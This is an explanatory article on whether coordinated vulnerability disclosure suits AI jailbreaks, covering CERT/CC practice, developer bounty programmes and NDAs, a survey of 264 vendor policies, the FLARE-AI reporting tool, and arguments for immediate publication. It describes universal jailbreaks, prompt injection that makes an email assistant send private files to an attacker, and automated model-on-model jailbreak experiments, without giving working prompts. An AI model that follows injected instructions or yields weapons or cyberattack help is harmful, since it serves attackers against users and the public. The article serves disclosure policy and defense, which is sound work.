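# Coordinated disclosure of AI jailbreaks when new ones can always be found

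## How software flaws are disclosed, and how jailbreaks differ

Coordinated disclosure is a common way of handling security flaws in software. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the two agree on when it will be fixed, and the details are made public afterwards. AI models have a different kind of weakness, called a jailbreak. This is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Blocking one jailbreak technique leaves indefinitely many others, and researchers, developers and governments disagree about how much of coordinated disclosure still makes sense for jailbreaks.

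### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they defeat

A safeguard is any measure against misuse of a model, and developers usually combine several. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a joint post by two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), that separates changes to the model itself from tools outside it. Changes to the model include refusal training, in which the developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge. The main outside tool is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Developers can also add monitoring, which means searching usage records for signs of misuse, and account controls such as suspension.

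The more of these layers a developer uses, the more a jailbreak has to do to succeed. If the model has only refusal training, the attacker just needs it to answer. If there is also a classifier, the request and the answer both have to get past it. If the developer monitors use, the attacker has to finish before the developer notices and closes the account. An input that works on the model alone can therefore fail on the product built around it.

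Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Someone trying to build a weapon has many questions to ask, and a universal jailbreak saves them from having to find a new technique for each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that universal jailbreaks are found even in the most advanced models, including one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. AISI had earlier found that safeguards were improving, but it could still bypass those of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

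### Silence, full disclosure and coordination

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can keep quiet, publish at once, or tell the maker first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, a clearing house for reports of such flaws, explains the reasons for each choice.

Staying silent about a flaw relies on the hope that no attacker will find it. Vendors sometimes prefer silence because it protects trade secrets and avoids bad press, and they may enforce it with non-disclosure agreements. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on how well silence works are scarce because the flaws are kept hidden. In a milder version, the vendor warns only its customers, which is impractical for software that anyone can download.

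Full disclosure means publishing a flaw immediately, without waiting for the developer, and typically with working attack code. Its defenders argue that users deserve to know about flaws in the software they use and can press the developer to act, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding. However, attackers also get those details before a fix exists.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about the flaw and proposes a date for making it public. Both sides keep the flaw secret until then, and this agreed period is called an embargo. If the vendor never answers, the finder may publish anyway when the time runs out. Many people still call this practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that term because it is vague and tends to turn a practical problem into one about good and bad people. Agreeing on a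 date still leaves the finder to decide how much to publish. After the embargo, the finder can release everything, or can withhold the attack code and publish only what users need to protect themselves.

### The life of one bug

The disclosure of a flaw in sudo in the summer of 2025 followed the usual course. Sudo is a small program, common on Linux computers, that lets approved users run commands with an administrator's powers. Rich Mirch of the security firm Stratascale found that any ordinary user of an affected machine could gain those powers without approval, and described the flaw in *Vulnerability advisory* (2025).

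According to the public advisory on Openwall (2025), a site that hosts a mailing list for security announcements, the fault came from a change in version 1.9.14 of sudo to how the program looked up files when a user asked it to work inside a different root directory. The maintainers reversed that change in version 1.9.17p1 and marked the whole feature for later removal.

The advisory and Mirch's account both appeared on 30 June, when the repaired version was ready. The entry in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025) dates from 24 June. Red Hat, which supplies Linux systems that include sudo and would have to pass on the patch, evidently had the details six days before the public.

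The danger continued after publication. On 3 July a user of Fedora, a Linux system associated with Red Hat, wrote under the same entry that Fedora's current versions still contained the flawed release and asked for an update. A day later another user reported that working attack code was circulating. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* later warned of reported attacks and urged administrators to update immediately. Publication had alerted attackers to the flaw, but it had also alerted the owners of exposed machines to an update that would close that particular hole.

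### What CERT/CC does

CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and hit about 6,000 computers in November 1988. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts how staff of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the response between universities. One of them, William Scherlis, then recommended a standing team. Twelve days after the worm appeared, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute reached an agreement, and in December DARPA (1988) announced the new Computer Emergency Response Team. DARPA wanted the team to connect experts during attacks and to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of system.

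CERT/CC issued public advisories from the start, but it did not firmly promise to publish reported flaws until 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that it would publish them after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, or earlier or later in unusual cases. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold attack code. The 45-day rule remains in place today. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* justifies it partly on the grounds that, without a dependable route to publication, many finders feel they can only make a vendor act by going public alone.

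A finder can hand much of the work to CERT/CC. The centre's analysts check the report and decide whether to take the case. If they do, they contact the vendor, set the embargo, and help to develop and test a patch. If other companies use the flawed component in their own products, the centre tries to get the patch to them privately before the embargo ends. It also shows the vendor and finder a draft of its advisory, usually a week or two before that date, and arranges an identifier in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The finder can still publish at any time, but the arrangement works because everyone knows the date.

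### The assumption behind the practice

All this effort is worthwhile if each patch removes its flaw permanently and if successive patches make new attacks harder to find. The second effect, called depletion, occurs if the pool is small enough. The pool is the set of attacks that exist against a system, whether or not anyone has found them. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations that are new to receiving reports, relies on depletion when it says that accepting reports will help to "reduce the number of vulnerabilities in your products or services". In the toolkit's scheme, a successful report moves from new to triaged to closed, and a repaired flaw is closed as "remediated".

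Software does not satisfy these conditions perfectly. The sudo flaw first appeared in version 1.9.14, so programmers were adding bugs while others were fixing them, and how far patching depletes the supply of ordinary bugs is disputed. But the first condition holds well enough, because a machine running the repaired version of sudo does not have that bug, and anyone can check the version number.

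### Where jailbreaks depart from it

Jailbreaks fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017, since revised online) defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. However, it is hard to establish that a jailbreak exists or that it is gone.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same input may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that machine-learning models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that reports of their flaws have to meet a statistical standard. They give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, because everyone expects some misses, but an easily repeated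 way around the filter is worth reporting. A jailbreak report is of the second kind, and the evidence for it is how often the jailbreak succeeds.

The evidence that a fix works is also a success rate. In an invented example, a fix cuts a jailbreak's chance of success from 50 per cent per attempt to 1 per cent. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An attacker with 300 attempts still succeeds about 95 times in 100. If monitoring closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker succeeds roughly 10 times in 100. The value of the fix therefore depends heavily on the safeguards around it, which was not true of the sudo patch.

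Developers also can't fix a jailbreak by removing a faulty line of code, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data and not from a programmer's explicit logic. For this reason, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in an older analysis that machine-learning flaws are harder to pin down than software bugs and often easy to exploit. It took some reassurance from how brittle attacks were at the time and how often they failed, but there are now universal jailbreaks that work consistently.

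A repair then usually means retraining either the model or a classifier that guards it. CSET expected such patches to close the hole only partly, and at some expense or loss of performance. With a jailbreak, the loss may be that the model refuses harmless requests resembling the attack. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon allows a rough comparison of two sets of repairs at OpenAI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined conventional software flaws with manipulation of the AI into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. When AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological-misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI responded with product changes, policy enforcement, further classifier training and stronger monitoring. These repairs were plainly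 less like removing a bug, but the summary does not give the time they took, so it is unclear whether they were slower.

People disagree about how serious this difference is. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also change it for every customer at once, so nobody has to wait for an update as the Fedora users did. But Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot see which version they are using and cannot reproduce the problem after a repair. Outsiders therefore have to take the developer's word that the problem has been fixed.

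A jailbreak may also work on models that separate companies built, an effect known as transfer, whereas a bug in sudo affects systems that contain sudo. In 2025, CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that transferred in this way as it would handle a bug. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected products for one technique and seven for the other, and says almost identical wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. It wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and altered their services. Yet its records for seven companies contain a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC listed DeepSeek's product among those affected by the first technique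 but also recorded the company as "Not Affected" by it. No entry gives a repaired version that users could look for.

People who find a weakness rarely have the means to trace it across the industry, as Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The same piece introduces FLARE-AI, a 2026 reporting tool that can send AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

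Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall or update the copies. Old software has a similar problem, and the CERT guide describes household devices that can be fixed only by replacing them. But the owner of a vulnerable computer is the likely victim of an attack, and so has a strong reason to install a fix. With a jailbreak, the person running the model is the attacker. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will not replace it with a safer version, and the people who might be harmed have nothing to install.

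That reversal also separates two steps that worked together in the sudo case, where the private report produced a patch and publication got the patch onto people's machines. When a developer repairs a hosted model, customers do not have to do anything, so publication is not needed to distribute the fix. It may still put pressure on a slow developer, alert rival companies, inform governments and customers, and give other researchers something to build on, but it may also give attackers a method that works elsewhere. Whether coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks therefore depends on what a private report to the developer achieves when other jailbreaks remain, and on what benefit or harm publication then adds.

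## The case for extending coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks

Supporters of coordinated disclosure for jailbreaks argue that private reports achieve little because researchers often have nowhere to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who had both reported jailbreaks themselves, made this case in August 2026. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They want AI companies to adopt the arrangement that software security settled on decades ago. They think this is urgent, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with explosives and planning attacks.

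### Where a report goes today

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties, paying outsiders who found jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before submitting anything. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

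Google instead pointed people to the feedback buttons in its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but could not describe the technique that produced it. Google also did not promise to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI offered, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers, and they listen to him, but he says that they dispute how serious his findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

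Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents its models' risks may create evidence of negligence for people who later sue it. Their explanation is a guess about motive, because a company with too few staff to answer reports would look the same from outside.

Researchers who do get into a bounty program are bound by an NDA that forbids them to publish without the company's consent, even after a fix. The NDA also does not clearly allow them to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Under the older practice in software, a researcher could tell other affected companies during the embargo. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of reporting them through a bounty.

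The developer also decides how serious each report is, often using private criteria. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a flaw in one developer's top category might barely interest another.

One recent programme comes close to what they want. The US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic then opened a channel for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel covers only this kind of misuse. Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons jailbreaks,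 which Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic may also believe that a leaked weapons jailbreak would do more damage.

### What the policies of 264 vendors cover

A wider survey supports much of this complaint. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from nine product categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They checked bug bounty platforms, search engines and the standard contact file that websites can publish for security researchers. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

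These totals make the leading developers look worse than they are. Only 8 per cent of companies that provide models had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Many of the other companies sell applications or data tools, and a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot fix that model.

For the policies that do mention AI, the table shows how many times Piao and colleagues found one accepting or excluding some of the main types of flaw.

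| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

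Companies readily accept reports of attacks on their systems, their customers' data and their intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports when the harm would fall on somebody else, as it does with most jailbreaks. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent fully.

Only 11 policies included a position on jailbreaks, so the counts are small, and companies sometimes accept reports that their policies do not mention. A generally welcoming policy can also exclude jailbreaks. For example, Piao and colleagues class Google as an "active supporter" of AI flaw reports because it explains in detail which reports it will and will not accept.

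Policies were also changing quickly. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in 2025 before the data end in August. The version for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, which Piao, Li and Woods (2026) summarised on a poster, has the same sample and main figures, so it does not cover Anthropic's cyber channel.

### The proposed reforms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes immediately:

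- Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rubric for severe jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert to judge whether a report qualifies. Ideally an independent expert would hear appeals. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the decision in published statistics.
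- Keep programmes open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some existing bounties last only a month or two and cover a narrow target.
- Share jailbreak data and repairs regularly with other developers, through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged.

In the medium term, they would give much of this work to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round, after checking who submitted them, and grade them against a common rubric with help from outside specialists who can tell whether a model's answer is really dangerous. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and help developers share fixes. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from developers' contributions. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks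 in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite CERT/CC as their model, but their proposal would restrict publication more. Someone who finds a software flaw may release everything once the embargo ends. Under their proposal, the NDA would still cover full prompts after a fix, so the public would learn about a technique without getting prompts they could use.

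### From vulnerabilities to flaws

The proposal builds on earlier efforts to widen what counts as reportable. The organisation behind the CVE list defines a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is narrower than CERT/CC's definition, which covers any violation of a security policy. A model that explains to a user how to make a weapon may have leaked no private data and may still be running normally. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) keeps the three properties in its definition of an AI security vulnerability, but lists attacks that circumvent a model's safety mechanisms among the ways to violate them.

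In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a different term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope its developer has defined. Whether a report is valid then depends on what the developer has said the model is for. They therefore want developers to write fuller model cards, the documents that describe a model's purpose and limits, and to extend the stated scope when many people use the model in ways nobody foresaw. Automated checks would help reproduce reports.

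An independent panel would settle disputes between reporters and companies. Cattell and colleagues expect both to make errors. A reporter may present ordinary mistakes as a scandal, and a company may dismiss a real flaw with statistics that outsiders cannot check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demand for independent grading addresses the same problem.

The organiser of two public AI testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON tried a similar scheme at the second, and described the results in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*. Participants earned bounties by using a set of test results to show that a model's behaviour contradicted a statement in its model card. They liked the exercise, but the organiser concluded that it would not scale if each company handled reports manually. A report might require a change to the model, or it might reveal a gap in the tests or the model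 card.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors that built on earlier proposals with a standard flaw report. The report would record which system was affected, how to reproduce the problem and which policy it violated. If the flaw lay in the model's answers, the report would also include how often the bad answer appeared. That frequency is useful for jailbreaks because a single success proves little.

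The 34 authors also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a cautious researcher may read them as forbidding the research. Finally, they propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that have built products on the model. Longpre and Appel note that publishing a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when the flaw transfers between systems.

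Both of these earlier schemes cover much more than jailbreaks, including biased answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower scope, which may make the clearinghouse easier to run.

### The cost of sorting reports

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by the British bodies NCSC and AISI from September 2025, discusses what running such a programme would involve. They call jailbreaks "safeguard bypasses", and Professional Security reports that they offered principles for both bounty and disclosure programmes. They drew partly on AISI's experience helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents.

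Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A developer should define the scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

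NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes but warned that sorting and managing reports could cost a lot. They also said that a developer needs sound basic security first, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how developers should fix the weaknesses, how to judge severity and how public the programmes should be.

The warning about cost matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs. Reports of bugs in a program should eventually become rarer if patching depletes the pool, but a developer cannot count on that when new jailbreaks can always be found. To check each jailbreak report, staff also have to repeat the attempt many times and may need a specialist to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI was already increasing the number of software reports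 and the work of sorting them. A published rubric would help staff quickly set aside reports that plainly fell short of it, but somebody would still have to read them.

### FLARE-AI and the response from developers

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most concrete attempt so far to build part of this system. The researchers first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

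FLARE-AI replaces separate forms with one. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and then see only the questions that apply. They can fill in up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory. Another question identifies cases of child sexual abuse material, which the tool directs to the proper authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Reporters can download the report in a machine-readable format and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a collection of unfixed flaws.

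Jailbreak reports could go to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC will handle reports submitted there through its usual process.

Developers had helped design FLARE-AI, but at its launch they had not clearly promised to act on the results. The 49 experts Longpre and colleagues consulted included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The organisations that worked on the tool included CERT/CC and Hugging Face as well as developers, and some of them had committed to connecting their systems to it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing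 to take part. Longpre and colleagues had tested prototypes with security researchers, but had not yet studied whether the tool leads to more reports or better coordination.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, welcomed the tool but expects such schemes to struggle with large numbers of minor complaints and to need the backing of an authoritative organisation (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). The US government could provide that backing under the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in June that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop a voluntary reporting programme. But the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose flaws in their own models,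 so it may not help an outside researcher whose emails a developer ignores.

### If fixes do not last

If attackers simply move to another jailbreak after each fix, all this reporting and sorting may seem to achieve very little.

Supporters reply that nobody expects to rid software of bugs either. Cattell and colleagues present coordinated disclosure as a response to the fact that developers cannot remove every vulnerability before release. Piao and colleagues see the same parallel, though with less enthusiasm. They quote the security researcher Ross Anderson's summary of the software industry's approach, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three", and note that researchers have found both modern computers and language models too complex to secure completely.

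The comparison shows that an endless supply of flaws is not enough reason to stop taking reports, but it leaves open whether fixes are worth as much in both cases, since a jailbreak fix may only lower a success rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument therefore also depends on their claim, made in reply to Google, that reported jailbreaks are usually fixable.

Another reply is that disclosure is useful even if the fixes are poor. The DEF CON organiser accepts in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that the ways to attack a language model are "nearly infinite" and that preventing all misbehaviour is impossible. The organiser still wants public records of flaws, because companies with reputations to protect will invest in security if they expect others to document their failures. The records would also warn businesses that build on a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the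 clearinghouse's statistics to show governments and the public how well each developer's safeguards work and how quickly it responds.

Such figures would be easy to misread. A developer that pays well for jailbreaks will probably receive more reports, so a high count may reflect a good programme rather than a weak model. The time taken to fix a jailbreak is also meaningless until somebody decides how far its success rate must fall before it counts as fixed. An independent clearinghouse could set that threshold and test the fixes itself, whereas a developer grading its own work would have a reason to be lenient. Publishing these statistics would not require anyone to publish a working jailbreak, so the case for them does not depend on the case for publishing methods.

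## The case that jailbreaks are not flaws to be reported and patched

Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw wait for a fix before they publish, which makes sense only if the fix is worth waiting for. Some developers and researchers doubt that any fix for a jailbreak lasts, because attackers soon find another one. As a result, several of these developers leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes, and some of these researchers publish attacks without telling the developer first.

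### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google's reward programme covered AI attacks that secretly changed another person's account, but not jailbreaks in the user's own session (Google, 2023). Google sent reports of those jailbreaks to a separate channel for problems with a model's content.

When Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, two of its security executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), defended this arrangement in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They wrote that the feedback function inside each product records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also quotes Google's view that a reward programme is not "the right format" for such problems, since its main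 purpose is to attract reports of security flaws and abuse and to pay for them promptly.

A company can confirm a flaw that exposes customers' accounts, repair it and pay the finder. But if it deals with jailbreaks by gradually retraining the whole model, no report leads to its own repair. Each report is one more training example, and a feedback button collects those more cheaply than a bounty does.

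Meta and SpaceXAI make a similar distinction. Meta asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. SpaceXAI, in a contact file under its former name, xAI, asks people to email jailbreaks to its safety team and reserves its bounty for product security. The file was valid until June 2026, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the same rule in August.

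OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty too. It may accept other flaws if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning there is something specific to fix. Even so, OpenAI runs a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology, and in 2026 it doubled the reward to $50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a similar Anthropic bounty of up to $25,000. Companies that pay this much for one jailbreak evidently expect to learn something from it, even if others remain.

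### What a feedback button leaves out

For reporting a single bad answer, a button that automatically records the model version may well be better than an email. But a universal jailbreak is a method, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no place to describe one. Google also doesn't acknowledge the feedback or let the sender track it. Its safety team could perhaps work out the method from a flagged conversation, if somebody first picked that conversation out from the ordinary complaints. The need for metadata doesn't justify leaving out the method, because a form could record the model version and also have a box for describing it.

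The number of reports is a better reason for caution. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its programme for open-source software after automated submissions rose sharply. Google said that many were invalid. Those reports concerned ordinary bugs, but a jailbreak channel would presumably attract false reports too, on top of the true ones. A developer could limit the work by accepting only universal jailbreaks, as the biology bounty does.

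Excluding jailbreaks doesn't keep them secret either. A finder the developer turns away has not agreed to any embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some such finders to publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They also cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

### Bargury's argument for publishing at once

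The security researcher Michael Bargury agrees that there is no lasting fix, but concludes that researchers should share attacks openly. He is discussing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. An assistant that summarises a user's inbox might follow an instruction hidden in one message and send private files to the attacker.

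Language models are prone to jailbreaks because they receive instructions and the material they read as the same kind of text. Developers label the source of each part, but the labels don't work reliably. Willison (2026) summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from untrusted input, and seem to be swayed by the style of the text.

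Bargury (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, objects to vendors asking researchers to report each successful injection privately. He argues that blocking one prompt does little to protect users because another turns up, often on the same day. Announcing a fix can even do harm by making people less alert to a danger that is still there.

Bargury thinks the remaining danger results from the vendor's choice of how much an agent may do. An agent that can browse and act freely is more useful than a restricted one, but an attacker who takes control of it gets the same powers. He puts OpenAI's Operator and Claude's Computer Use, which operate a computer for the user, at the powerful and risky end of the range. Organisations must decide whether to accept that risk, and Bargury thinks they can't decide sensibly until they see vivid examples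 of what could go wrong. He therefore regards a successful injection as a demonstration of the vendor's choice. He also doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features for safety unless the public is watching.

He still wants private reports when a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it. Such a report should concern the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

For everything else, he would treat prompt injection like malware. A general-purpose operating system will always be able to run malicious programs. When defenders find a new one, they publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, as soon as they can, rather than reporting the program privately to Microsoft or Apple, and nobody considers malware fixed once that hash is on a blocklist.

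The comparison with malware is weakest on hashes, which let defenders recognise a file without giving anyone the file. Prompts have no good equivalent, because a hash of a prompt's exact wording stops matching when an attacker changes one word, and publishing the wording means publishing the attack. Shared malware has also usually come from real attacks, so criminals already have it, whereas a prompt that a researcher has just devised may be new to them.

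### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The user carries out a jailbreak but is the victim of a prompt injection. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which sets out the rules of a bounty programme for generative AI, classes an attack as a prompt injection if it makes an application read, write or run something without authorisation, and as a jailbreak if it affects only the model's output.

This difference weakens Bargury's argument about informed choice. A company that has seen an injection succeed can cut off the agent's access to its email, but the possible victims of a jailbreak have no such option. Governments and businesses that build on the model could use the information, but they could learn most of what they need from a success rate and a redacted answer, without the prompt.

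Bargury's point about design choices carries over better. Developers decide how strict to make their safeguards, and stricter ones refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic says it does not intend to block all cybersecurity-related use of Fable 5, because it wants defenders to be able to search their own code for vulnerabilities, although attackers could use the same ability. Customers and the public have an interest in which uses a developer allows. Anthropic still invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for review, so a developer can acknowledge a trade-off and also want reports of individual jailbreaks.

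His exception for unwitting mistakes also applies. Suppose a developer forgot to run its classifier in one of its products. That mistake would have a definite fix, and publishing it before it was fixed would help attackers for no good reason. OpenAI's condition about discrete remedies covers much the same cases. However, someone who has only seen a jailbreak succeed often can't tell whether it exposes an oversight or a limitation the developer knows about. Usually only the developer can tell, which is a reason to ask before publishing.

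### When the technique is already public

Some researchers skip the private report for the narrower reason that the type of attack is already in the literature. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used one language model to attack three others (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The test covered five harmful goals per target model, each in a conversation of up to ten rounds. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the developers before publishing, on the grounds that the successful attacks used widely known ways of framing a request and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

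Owiredu-Ashley nonetheless withheld the exact prompts from the public because they could give attackers "operational uplift". The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact prompts would help attackers, they contain useful information that the published category lacks, and developers could use it too, for instance to train a classifier. Sending the prompts privately to the developers would have carried little of the risk that led Owiredu-Ashley to withhold them.

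The results also suggest that knowing the category is not enough to jailbreak a model, since eleven of the fifteen conversations produced no jailbreak. On one goal, the same framing succeeded immediately against Claude and Gemini, while the attacker never got GPT-5.2 to comply. But Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each pairing of goal and model, so these differences may be due to chance.

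The small sample is a better excuse for not reporting. Owiredu-Ashley may also have had nowhere suitable to send the results. The OpenAI and Anthropic bounties concentrated on weapons, while the goals in the experiment included a phishing email and a fake academic abstract. Developers also might not welcome many such reports. The experiment took 65 minutes, and Owiredu-Ashley lists the attacker model among the materials for release, so other people could produce more prompts like the ones the paper leaves out.

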